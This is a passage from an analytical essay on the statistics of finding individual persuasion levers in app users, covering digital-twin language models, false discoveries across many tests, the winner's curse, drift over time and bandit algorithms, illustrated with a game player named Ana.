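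They recommend judging a model by its *regret*, the average difference between the outcome of the best decision for each customer and the outcome of the decision the model recommends. By this measure, confounded data can sometimes be good enough. If the company's logs exaggerate everyone's response but still put people in the right order, the company can use them to decide whom to target. Logs are also much more plentiful than experimental data, so the added precision of a model trained on them may make up for its bias.

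The N-of-1 example shows that rough estimates can still be useful. Suppose the company ranks users by their own results and prompts the top half. Its gain over prompting a random half is proportional to the correlation between estimated and true effects, which is the square root of reliability. After 30 days, reliability is 0.27, so the correlation is 0.52. The company would get about half of the extra benefit that perfect knowledge would bring, even though nearly three-quarters of the variation in its estimates is noise.

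However, someone has to check whether the ranking is right. Targeting the students most likely to apply without a reminder worked well, and for large groups it beat the causal forest, while targeting those least likely to apply worked badly. Both rules had sounded plausible, and Athey and colleagues could tell which was better only because they had a randomised experiment. Confounding can also change the ranking itself, as it does when an analysis of logs overestimates how much adverts increase purchases by loyal customers.

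Even a profitable ranking doesn't identify individual causal levers. After 30 days of trials, it would misclassify about one in three users as above or below average.

### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

So far, the company has had to learn everything about the countdown from its own users. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, including published experiments, so the company could use one to make a first guess about a prompt that nobody has tried. That guess would replace m in the shrinkage formula until real results came in.

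A *digital twin*, a more ambitious version of this idea, is a language model given detailed information about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would. Researchers could ask Ana's twin about the same evening with the countdown and without it, though Ana herself can live that evening only one way. The difference between the two answers would be a prediction of the countdown's effect on her. Its accuracy depends on three separate abilities: getting averages right, predicting individual answers, and predicting how individuals respond to a treatment.

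Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of the first two. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, preferences, reasoning and background. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared the people's answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

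The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations. By the researchers' own comparison, asking about ten real people would give a similarly accurate average. The results for individuals were:

| Information about each person | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation between predicted and real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
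| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the real one. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts, but they did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order, which matters more for targeting.

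Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. If a twin predicted responses to the countdown equally well, it would be about as informative as 17 randomised decisions, or between three and four days of experiments on Ana. That head start could be valuable to a company with millions of new users, but it would not replace the experiments.

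Some earlier tests gave more encouraging figures. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which researchers built digital twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reportedly predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. The study also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across the questions each person answered. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing popular opinions, without capturing how the person differs from others.

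One reason for the weak results is a kind of excessive shrinkage. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. The twins' answers were also too rational. They reflected facts that their human counterparts didn't know, and failed to reproduce some well-known quirks in how people choose. For example, the twins strongly preferred the default option in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that they had learned the published result. A twin that is too rational is less useful for discovering a person's weaknesses.

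Better methods may help. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, reorganised each person's earlier answers into a profile of their background, how they make decisions and what they value. In a test with 100 people, using these profiles instead of the raw answers raised accuracy in predicting unseen answers by about 1.2 percentage points. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes two open models trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies outside their training data, these models matched the overall spread of human answers 12 to 13 per cent better than GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues found no clear improvement when they switched to newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any they tried.

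None of these results measures how well a twin predicts an individual's response to a treatment. The closest evidence is about average effects. Peng and colleagues report that earlier twins built from the same 500 questions reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Accuracy on answers doesn't show that a twin can predict individual treatment responses either, because predicting what Ana spends is different from predicting how the countdown changes her spending.

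The simulation can reintroduce confounding. If a description of Ana's evening mentions a countdown, the model may treat the countdown as evidence of what kind of player she is or how close she was to buying, and change its prediction for that reason. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations in studies where different participants saw different versions of a question, and they link this to earlier evidence that language models do not reliably treat such differences as random.

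The company could test its twins without knowing anyone's true individual effect. It would use each twin to predict the countdown's effect on that user, sort the users into four groups by predicted effect, and randomly decide whether each user sees the countdown. If the measured effect was no larger in the group with the highest predictions than in the group with the lowest, the twins would not have helped the company choose whom to prompt. If it was larger, the company would still have to check whether 14 demographic facts could have produced the same ranking.

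## Searching through many candidate levers

The calculations so far mostly concern a single prompt, the countdown. To find out what sways Ana, the company would have to search through hundreds of combinations of prompt and hour, and the more of them it tries, the more will, by chance, seem to work.

### How chance produces false levers

Suppose the company tests 1,000 candidates on Ana, only ten of which make her play longer. It tests each candidate with a week of randomised decisions and flags it if the estimated effect is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If a real lever adds five minutes of play, an effect of 0.5 in the running example, a week's test has about a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. This chance is called the test's *power*.

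| | Candidates | Chance of a flag | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real levers | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| No effect | 990 | 5% | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 52.5 |

Only about 3 of some 52 flagged levers are real. In general,

share of flagged levers that are real = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of candidates that work, P is the power and α is the significance threshold. Here π is 1 per cent, and the share is about 6 per cent. If half of the candidates worked, the same test would be right about 86 per cent of its flags. A long list of speculative candidates is therefore the worst place to look for levers with a weak test.

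Even the three real levers look stronger than they are. After a week, the standard error is 0.34, so only estimates above about 0.66 are significant. A lever with a true effect of 0.5 reaches significance only if chance inflates its estimate by at least a third. This is an example of the *winner's curse*, in which the top result in a noisy comparison is probably ahead partly because of luck.

A significant result from a small experiment can greatly exaggerate the true effect. A published experiment with 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of buttons raised the click rate by 55 per cent. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison in three tests with about two to three million users each. The increases were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none clearly different from zero. They calculate that if the true increase had been 2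 per cent, a significant result from the original experiment would have exaggerated it by a factor of about 28 on average. At five decisions a day, Ana would take six months to provide 919 observations.

### False discoveries in commercial tests

Companies that test ideas on their whole customer base have the same problem in a milder form. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) examined 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimate that 18 to 25 per cent of results significant at the 5 per cent level were false discoveries, meaning the change had no effect. At the 10 per cent level, their estimate is 28 to 37 per cent.

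The main reason was that about 70 per cent of the changes had no effect, though low power played a smaller part. Someone at each company had presumably thought these changes worth trying, so an automated search through every prompt and hour would probably include a larger share of candidates with no effect. In the example with Ana, 99 per cent of candidates have no effect, and 94 per cent of the flagged candidates are false positives.

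### Correcting for the number of tests

The traditional remedy controls the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of flagging even one ineffective candidate. If no candidate works, eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 34 per cent chance of at least one false flag, and twenty tests have a 64 per cent chance. With 1,000 tests, a false flag is practically certain. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 candidates must pass at 0.005 per cent. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5 per cent.

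A company may not mind a few false flags if most are right. It can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses each candidate's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the candidate had no effect:

1. Rank the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Give each rank its own limit. For 1,000 candidates and a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, the limit is 0.00005 for the first, 0.0001 for the second and 0.0005 for the tenth.
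3. Find the last candidate in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and flag it and everyone ranked above it.

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) test the effect of a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without correction for multiple comparisons, at six when controlling the false discovery rate, and at five with a Bonferroni correction.

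Both methods make it harder to detect real levers. If the company applied Bonferroni to its one-week tests of Ana, their power would fall from 30 per cent to about half a per cent. The company would identify almost no false levers, but would almost certainly miss all ten real ones.

### Why candidates cost more than corrections

The company can restore the power by collecting more data, and surprisingly little is enough. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, work out how much. A single test at the 5 per cent level requires an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, the bar rises to 4.06 and the total to 4.90. The standard error shrinks with the square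 root of the amount of data, so the data have to grow by a factor of

(4.90 / 2.80)² ≈ 3.06

The factor grows slowly because extreme results quickly become rare under a bell curve, so a slightly higher threshold excludes many more false levers. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5 per cent requires even less data. If ten of the 1,000 candidates are real and the company wants to detect eight of them, it needs about 2.4 times as much data as a single test would.

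The table applies Lazzeroni and Ray's factors to levers with an effect of 0.5 on Ana, at five decisions a day.

| Candidates | Data per candidate, relative to a single test | Time per candidate | Time to test all of them in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 days | 25 days |
| 10 | 1.69 | 42 days | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 3.06 | 77 days | 211 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 127 days | 350,000 years |

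Even without the correction, testing 1,000 candidates in turn would take 69 years. The correction roughly triples the time, whereas giving each candidate its own trials multiplies it by 1,000. Geneticists can test a million genetic variants in the same group of patients because each patient carries all of them at once, but Ana can see only one prompt at a time, so she needs separate trials for each candidate.

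The company can test candidates with less data if they are features of one prompt, such as its colour, wording and sound. It can then randomise each feature separately and use every decision to test all of them. This works well as long as the effect of one feature doesn't depend much on the others, which rules out levers that consist of a particular combination. The company can also retest only the candidates that passed a first round, and Berman and Van den Bulte recommend considering two-stage designs for commercial tests. If it tested each of Ana's 52 flagged candidates for another 25 days, about five would pass again at the 5 per cent level, and roughly half of those would be real. But the second round would add 3.6 years to the 19 years for the first, and it couldn't recover the seven real levers that the first round missed.

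An analyst can search old logs with seemingly little effort, testing thousands of recorded circumstances against the same purchases. Corrections for multiple testing deal only with links that arise by chance. With enough nights on record, a link due to confounding, such as the one between Ana's late scrolling and her spending, would pass any significance threshold.

### Comparisons that nobody counts

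To make a correction, the analyst also has to know how many comparisons were made. In *Time to get personal?*, Bastiaansen, Kunkels and colleagues show that there can be many reasonable ways to search one person's data. They gave 12 research teams the diary of a 25-year-old man with depression and anxiety. Four times a day for 30 days, he had rated 23 feelings and behaviours, such as worry, fatigue and avoiding people. He had also answered three questions a day about his sleep. The teams had to advise his clinician on which symptoms to treat first.

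No two teams gave the same advice. One chose no targets and the others chose between 2 and 16. Irritability, restlessness and worry were the most popular targets, each chosen by seven teams. Two teams used the same general method. They grouped related items and then tested whether each group predicted the others at the next survey. One team formed three groups, found no significant links between them and chose nine items with the most severe average ratings. The other formed five groups, found significant links and chose a group of four items.

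Most teams examined whether one rating predicted another a few hours later. With 23 items, there are 506 such links, and the man had completed only 113 surveys. Grouping the items reduces the number of links, but teams must then choose how to group them. Many teams also had to decide how to fill in missing answers and whether to remove trends. A team may report only a few tests, although it might have made different choices if the data had been different.

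Teams disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. Some looked for the worst symptoms and others for those that seemed to drive the rest, so different answers don't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Nobody knows which targets were right, because the study didn't treat the patient according to each list. But the teams were more confident than their agreement justified. The median team rated the clinical usefulness of its own targets at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The team that chose no targets thought the estimates were too uncertain.

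Deciding when to stop a test is another hidden comparison. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 73 per cent of experimenters on a commercial platform stopped just when a positive effect reached 90 per cent confidence. Among experiments stopped this way, the false discovery rate rose from 33 to 40 per cent. A system that checks Ana's results every evening and stops at the first good result would make the same error.

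### How good the best-looking lever is

The company may ignore statistical significance and use whichever lever has worked best on Ana so far. The gain from doing so follows from the reliability formula.

Suppose there are k levers with the same average effect across users, so no generic choice is better than another. Their effects on Ana differ from that average independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each estimate adds an error with variance 4s²/n. If reliability is ρ², the estimates have a standard deviation of

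√(σ² + 4s²/n) = σ/ρ

Let mₖ be the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.87 for twenty. The winner's estimate then exceeds the average by σmₖ/ρ. Only a fraction ρ² of that lead is real, so the targeting gain is

gain = ρ² × σmₖ/ρ = ρσmₖ

With 20 levers at 100 decisions each, half of them without a prompt, the standard error of each estimate is 0.2. Since σ is 0.1, reliability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and ρ is 0.45. If the average effect is zero, the winning lever has an expected estimated effect of 0.42, or about four minutes of extra play. Its true expected effect is 0.08, or about 50 seconds. A company that knew Ana's true response to all 20 levers could choose the best one, with an expected effect of 0.19.

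This test takes 2,000 decisions, or 400 days. The next table divides the same 2,000 decisions among different numbers of levers.

| Levers | Decisions per lever | Reliability | Winner's apparent effect | Winner's true expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.005 | 4.60 | 0.02 |

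Searching through more levers makes the winner look better, but beyond about ten levers the true gain falls. The company could do better by prompting Ana on every occasion and comparing the levers only with one another. With 20 levers, this would raise the gain to 0.13, but the company would no longer learn whether the winner works better than not prompting her.

A few strong levers would be easier to find than many weak ones. Suppose each of the 20 levers has an effect of 0.5 on 4 per cent of users and none on the rest, so that σ is still about 0.1. After 100 decisions per lever, about 44 per cent of users would have a winner that really affects them, and the winner's expected effect across all users would be 0.22 instead of 0.08.

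### Whether better models remove the problem

Gelman and colleagues argue that multiple comparisons mostly stop being a problem if the analyst uses a *hierarchical model*, which estimates all the effects together and shrinks each towards the others. The model also estimates how much the effects vary, and shrinks extreme estimates heavily if the effects seem to vary little. The Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and only widens their margins of error. Gelman and colleagues also doubt that effects are ever exactly zero, and worry more about getting their direction or size wrong.

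Gelman and colleagues compared standard tests with a hierarchical model in simulations based on a study of exam coaching at eight schools. When the true effects differed little compared with the noise, standard tests found 7 per cent of the comparisons between schools significant, but only 63 per cent of these had the right direction. The model found 0.5 per cent significant, and 89 per cent of these had the right direction. When the true effects varied twice as much, standard tests found 12 per cent significant, with 86 per cent of these in the right direction, and the model found 3 per cent significant, with 96 per cent in the right direction. They acknowledge that making comparisons more reliable means they "claim confidence in fewer of them".

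In the example with 20 levers, a hierarchical model works as they say. It multiplies the winner's apparent effect of 0.42 by the reliability of 0.2 and gets the correct figure, 0.08. But since it shrinks all 20 estimates by the same proportion, it picks the same winner, and Ana plays no longer than before. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) similarly find in simulations of commercial tests that corrections can improve the estimate of what the winner will achieve, but that uncorrected averages did best for choosing a winner.

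Shrinkage improves the choice when some levers have more data than others. Suppose one lever has an estimated effect of 0.6 after ten decisions and another has 0.3 after 400. The model shrinks these estimates to 0.01 and 0.15, so the second lever ranks higher. This helps a system that keeps testing levers while choosing among them. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) finds, in 17 Facebook experiments, that shrinkage makes such a search more robust by concentrating it on options close to the best.

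The model also has to assume roughly the right distribution of effects. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that shrinking all results equally can be too aggressive when experiments differ. Their method, developed at Meta, shrinks extreme results less to preserve strong effects. In the running example, it would reduce the winner's 0.42 only to about 0.23. If effects follow a bell curve, that is almost three times the correct value. They also point out that even a Bayesian model must correct for selection if someone tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests.

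No model can make up for missing data when a company searches through 1,000 candidates. Suppose a model correctly assumes that one candidate in 100 has an effect of 0.5 and the rest have none. A candidate with an estimated effect of 0.7 after a week would be flagged, but under this model it has only a 7 per cent chance of being real. The company would no longer mistake that candidate for a proven lever, but it still wouldn't know which ten of the 1,000 work.

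### Whether a manipulator needs to be right

Someone who only wants to profit from Ana may accept that uncertainty. Basu and Berman (2024) note in *Ranking by Lifts* that a false discovery may cost nothing beyond the expense of implementing a useless change. For a prompt, that expense is close to zero.

The examples support this reply. Of the 52 flagged candidates, only 6 per cent are real, but the one with the highest estimate is real about 36 per cent of the time. Even a very weak test can be useful. If the company gives each of 20 levers four decisions, which takes 16 days, the lever with the highest estimate will appear to add about 19 minutes of play. It actually adds about 11 seconds on average, and it works better than the average lever for only 57 per cent of users. But at five prompts a day, those 11 seconds would add up to about 15,000 extra hours of play every day across a million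 users.

False levers do harm if they end the search. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues assume that experimenters who think they have found something stop looking for anything better. On that assumption, they estimate that a false discovery means missing out on 1.95 per cent in lift, which is more than the lift achieved by about three-quarters of the tested changes. A system that never stops searching can avoid much of this loss, but it has to keep using some of Ana's decisions to try levers that may not work.

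Personalisation has less of an advantage when compared with a generic message. The formula assumes that all levers have the same average effect, which is the best case for personalisation. If the averages of the 20 levers differed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best generic lever would add about 0.09 per prompt. A company with a million users could identify that lever in about a day by pooling their results, whereas 400 days of tests on Ana alone yield a gain of 0.08. The company could still personalise, but the lever it chose for Ana would have to work better than the best generic one.

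## Levers that change over time

Four hundred days of tests on Ana can identify her best lever only if she responds to each lever the same way throughout. But people get used to messages, their lives change, and some work out what the company is doing. The company can't simply discard old results when this happens, because it needs hundreds of results to distinguish a lever's effect from noise.

### Four sources of change

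*Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated message. The first trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that prompts inactive adults to move, shows how fast it can happen. Up to five times a day for six weeks, the app chose at random whether to send each of 44 people a suggestion suited to their situation, and a tracker counted their steps over the next half-hour. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that a suggestion raised the step count by 66 per cent at first, but by 14 per cent on average over the trial. Suggestions to go for a walk raised it by 107 per cent at first and by 24 per cent on average. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the effect of these walking suggestions was undetectable by day 29.

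Other messages have also become less effective over time. In a six-week trial of *daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* among 93 students, a message initially added 729 steps a day, but the effect then declined. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) analysed two years of text-message offers from a mobile phone company in the Middle East. The more offers a customer had recently received, the less effect the next one had, and the response took more than eight weeks without an offer to return close to its original level.

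*Change in the person* can alter a response even if the message is new. The phone company's offers increased spending among customers who had barely used their phones in the past month, but reduced it among the heaviest users, who may have used the free credit instead of buying minutes. The average customer's weekly usage had a standard deviation of about one and a half times its mean, so customers can move between these groups, and an offer that increases someone's spending one month may reduce it a few months later.

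The fading HeartSteps prompts may be partly another example. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, reanalysed data from 37 participants to estimate how each prompt affected their average daily steps in the sixth week. A prompt at the start added an estimated 344 steps a day, and the estimate fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision. Both figures are consistent with zero. If the pattern is real, Qian suggests, later prompts may have done less because people were tired of them or because walking had already become a habit. People who are tired of prompts may need a rest from them, while people who have formed a habit no longer need them.

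*Change in the surroundings*, such as holidays, price rises and new rival games, often affects many people at once, which makes it easier to detect. Ebbes and colleagues found that the effect of offers varied only slightly from week to week once they had allowed for the campaign and the customers involved. Other settings may be less stable. The model that Gordon and colleagues trained on Facebook campaigns from 2019 was less accurate for those from 2020, although they didn't establish why.

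*Resistance* begins when a person notices the attempt. Once Ana realises that the countdown always restarts, a month without it may not restore its effect. She may also distrust the game's other prompts, or refuse to buy something she would otherwise have wanted. Resistance is hard to observe because a log doesn't record suspicion. The closest case here is the phone company, whose offers seemed to backfire with fewer than 1 per cent of customers. Ebbes and colleagues suggest that these customers may have learned to delay purchases until the next offer, but they didn't test this.

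People who resist a lever may also disappear from the data. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response to a health app can be a sign of disengagement. If Ana turns off notifications because the countdown annoys her, the company stops getting results from her just as the lever fails. The countdown then looks more effective than it is, because the results come only from the users who remain.

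The company has some control over the changes it causes. Research on *bandits*, algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results, distinguishes these changes from others. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) calls options "rested" if they change because the algorithm uses them, and "restless" if they change regardless. Habituation and resistance are mostly rested, so the company can slow them by prompting Ana less often. But it then learns more slowly, while her life and surroundings keep changing.

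### How far back to look

Suppose the countdown's effect on Ana moves up or down by a small random amount, with variance q, between one decision and the next. The company estimates today's effect from her last w decisions.

As in the earlier calculations, noise contributes an error variance of 4s²/w. Drift adds a second error, because a result from j decisions ago measures an effect that has since moved by a random amount with variance qj. Within the window these movements partly cancel out, leaving a variance of about qw/3. Together,

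squared error ≈ 4s²/w + qw/3

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

best window = √(12s²/q)

smallest squared error = 4s × √(q/3)

In the running example, s is 1 and the company makes five decisions a day. If the effect typically drifts by 0.1 over 100 days, or 500 decisions, then q = 0.01/500 = 0.00002. The best window is about 775 decisions, or 155 days.

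| Results used | Error from noise | Error from drift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Last 80 days | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Last 155 days | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Last year | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Last 4 years | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Even with the best window, the error is about 0.10, as large as the differences between users that the company is trying to find. Averaging four years of coin flips would give a larger error than using only the last month. The company could instead use all of its results and give recent ones more weight, but for this kind of drift even the best weighting only lowers the error from 0.102 to 0.095. More history can't lower it further, because the older results measure a response that Ana no longer has.

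Slower drift reduces the error. If the effect took 1,000 days to drift by 0.1, the best window would be about 490 days and the error would be 0.06. The company could also collect results faster, but the error falls only with the fourth root of the number of decisions per day. To halve the error, the company would have to make 80 decisions a day about Ana instead of five and show her the countdown 40 times a day, and she would probably tire of it long before the estimate improved.

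An error of 0.10 matters much less if the countdown has an effect of 0.5 on Ana. Drift of this size therefore hides ordinary differences between people, but unusually strong levers remain detectable unless they also fade faster, as the HeartSteps prompts did.

Drift is also a much smaller problem for the generic message. A million users provide five million decisions a day, so the company can estimate each day's average effect to within about 0.001 from that day's results alone. If everyone starts to tire of the countdown, the company will know by the evening and can switch to another prompt. It needs months of Ana's own data only to measure drift that is specific to her.

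### What an algorithm can guarantee

A company may not need to know the size of each effect if it can keep choosing good prompts as Ana changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, prove how well any algorithm can do this in the worst case. Here, *regret* is the total shortfall over T decisions compared with always choosing whichever option is best at that moment. With K options, the smallest regret that an algorithm can guarantee is roughly proportional to

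(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

V is the *variation budget*, a limit on how much the options' average results may change in total. This total is the sum, over all T decisions, of the largest change in any option's average result between one decision and the next.

Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per decision, which is proportional to (K × V/T)^(1/3). If V is fixed, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows. Halving it takes eight times as many decisions, compared with four times as many for a person who never changes. An algorithm can therefore adapt to Ana's new job or break-up, and the mistakes it makes in the meantime eventually have little effect on the average.

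If Ana keeps changing at a steady rate, as with the random drift in the window example, V grows in proportion to T and the average shortfall never disappears. The company can still profit from her, since a small constant shortfall may leave most of the gain intact, but it can't expect to eliminate the shortfall with experience. To halve the guaranteed shortfall, the rate of change would have to fall to an eighth of its current value.

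Besbes and colleagues link this limit to a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting", the same trade-off that determines the best window. Their algorithm discards everything it has learned at fixed intervals. In simulations with two options and a fixed variation budget, its regret grew roughly as T to the power of 0.70, where T is the number of decisions, close to the predicted exponent of two-thirds. When they let the variation grow almost as fast as T, regret grew in proportion to T.

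Better ways of discarding or down-weighting old data make little difference. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic restarts, a sliding window and a gradual discount on old results can all achieve the lowest possible growth rate for worst-case regret, where regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

However, the worst case is much harder to learn from than most people's behaviour. In the proof, one option is slightly better than the rest, and the best option changes at random after each stretch of decisions, before any algorithm can reliably identify it. Nothing learned in one stretch helps in the next. Real changes often follow a pattern that an algorithm can exploit.

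Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, study options that lose effect with use and recover with rest. Their algorithm is given the rule for how use and rest change each option, but must learn how effective the option is and how worn out it was at the start. Its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero even if the effects keep rising and falling. In tests based on data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, the algorithm had lower regret than existing methods.

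This helps a company whose users get bored, since it can learn when to pause a prompt. But the guarantee holds only if the algorithm assumes the right rule. An algorithm that assumes the countdown regains its effect after a pause will keep showing it to Ana after she has seen through it.

### From one campaign to the next

Many companies run one experiment on customers, train a model on the results and use the model to target a later campaign. Duncan Simester, Artem Timoshenko and Spyros Zoumpoulis tested this practice in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, with two large field experiments on promotions for new customers. They used the first to train seven machine-learning methods to decide who should get which promotion. In the second, they compared the resulting policies with one another and with policies that treated everyone alike.

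With ideal training data, methods that modelled customers' responses did better than methods that relied on similar customers or sorted people into classes. That advantage vanished when the training data had flaws common in practice. One is *covariate shift*, where the mix of customers changes between the experiment and the campaign. Another is *concept shift*, where customers with the same characteristics come to respond differently, which is what nonstationarity means here. The modelling methods made better use of the information in the first experiment, so they lost more when that information was no longer accurate.

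A company that runs many experiments can try to separate what is specific to one campaign from what lasts. Ebbes and colleagues had unusually good data for this. Over 96 weeks, the phone company ran 140 different campaigns, most of them many times, and each time it randomly withheld the offer from some eligible customers. The data cover about 580,000 customers, who took part in an average of 28 weekly tests. About 79 per cent of eligible customers got the offer, so the average customer received an offer in roughly 22 tests and no offer in roughly six.

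They modelled the effect of an offer on how much a customer spent over the next 30 days as

effect = overall average + campaign + week + customer

The customer's part has two components. One depends on the customer's recent usage and offers, so it can change from week to week. The other is a lasting responsiveness that no recorded variable explains, which the model infers from the customer's responses across all the tests. The table shows how much each source contributes to the spread of estimated effects (as a share of the summed standard deviations) and to the extra revenue from targeting.

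| Source of differences | Share of the spread | Share of the targeting value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's lasting responsiveness | 61% | 83% |
| Customer's recent usage and offers | 30% | 5% |
| Campaign design | 6% | 9% |
| Week | 4% | 2% |

These results support the idea that individuals differ in ways a company can learn only by experimenting on them repeatedly. Who received the offer mattered far more than what it was or when it arrived.

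The practical gain was modest, though. Sending offers only to customers with a positive predicted effect would raise revenue by 1.1 per cent over the company's own policy, with offers going to half of the eligible customers instead of 80 per cent. Sending the same number of offers to randomly chosen customers would raise revenue by 0.2 per cent. The predicted differences between customers were also much too large. In tests left out of the model's training, a gap of $10 between two predicted effects corresponded to a real gap of only about $1.20. Ebbes and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about individual customers may inflate the share of the spread attributed to customers, which is one reason they also calculated the targeting value.

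The lasting component is also too general to identify a lever for Ana, because each customer has a single figure for responsiveness across all 140 campaigns. That figure can help the company decide whether to send Ana an offer, but not which offer would suit her better than it suits other customers.

The study also does not establish that responsiveness lasts. The model treats responsiveness as constant over the whole two years. To check the predictions, Ebbes and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen test per customer, so a prediction for week 40 could draw on the same customer's behaviour in week 80. A company that wants to use the model next year will not have such later data. Training on the first year and predicting the second would test stability better, and the phone company's records are long enough to do this.

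### Lasting dispositions and passing states

The window calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that Ana's response can drift without limit. If her response instead fluctuates around a fixed personal level, old results remain useful because the fluctuations average out. Suppose the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.07 and each fades over about 200 days. Four years of coin flips would then measure Ana's personal level with an error of about 0.04, compared with 0.22 in the table.

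Some responses probably depend on lasting traits. People whose genes make them break down caffeine slowly, for example, will probably keep losing more sleep from coffee than others. Someone who hates missing out may still hate it in ten years. A company that found such a disposition could keep appealing to it with new prompts as the old ones stopped working.

But a stable disposition doesn't guarantee a stable response. Ana may still hate missing out but have learned to ignore countdowns. New wording may not help for long, since the phone company's customers tired of offers even though the campaigns differed. To show that a lever lasts for years, a company would have to measure the same people's responses to randomised prompts years apart, not just show that their personalities or spending habits had stayed the same.

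A system may not need a lasting lever if it can recognise a passing state. Suppose the countdown adds five minutes of play when a user has just failed a level three times in a row, and otherwise has no effect. If a tenth of Ana's decisions in a month follow such failures, the countdown's average effect on her is 0.5 minutes per decision. If three-tenths do, it is 1.5 minutes. A company that looks only at her monthly averages would conclude that the lever had changed, although the underlying rule is the same in both months. If the company also records failed levels, it can learn that rule from a million other users and apply it to Ana on her first evening.

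Health apps already adapt to change over time in a simple way. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) reports that recently deployed systems give the algorithm information such as how many prompts a person has recently received. The learning algorithm in a later HeartSteps trial used such information, and sensors that detect physical reactions during a conversation could supply much more immediate information. The phone company could likewise send offers whenever a customer's usage is low, without assuming that it will stay low.

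This is a serious answer to the problem of drift, and it may be the easier method for a manipulator. It needs one good measurement at the right moment instead of a long history of each person, so it works only if the system can detect the state that matters. The game's log records failed levels, for example, but not an argument with a friend. Because the rule is the same for everyone, the company can use it to predict when Ana is susceptible, but not how she differs from other users in the same state. Ana may also learn the rule herself if the game shows her the countdown after every third failure.

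## Systems that experiment on their users

A company that wants to know when the countdown works on Ana can vary it at random while she plays, observe the results and adjust, rather than rely on old logs. This is the strongest argument against the limits on finding individual levers. The system produces its own experimental data and can keep testing indefinitely. It can start from what it has learned about millions of other users, and its estimates can be poor as long as its choices improve.

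### How a bandit algorithm works

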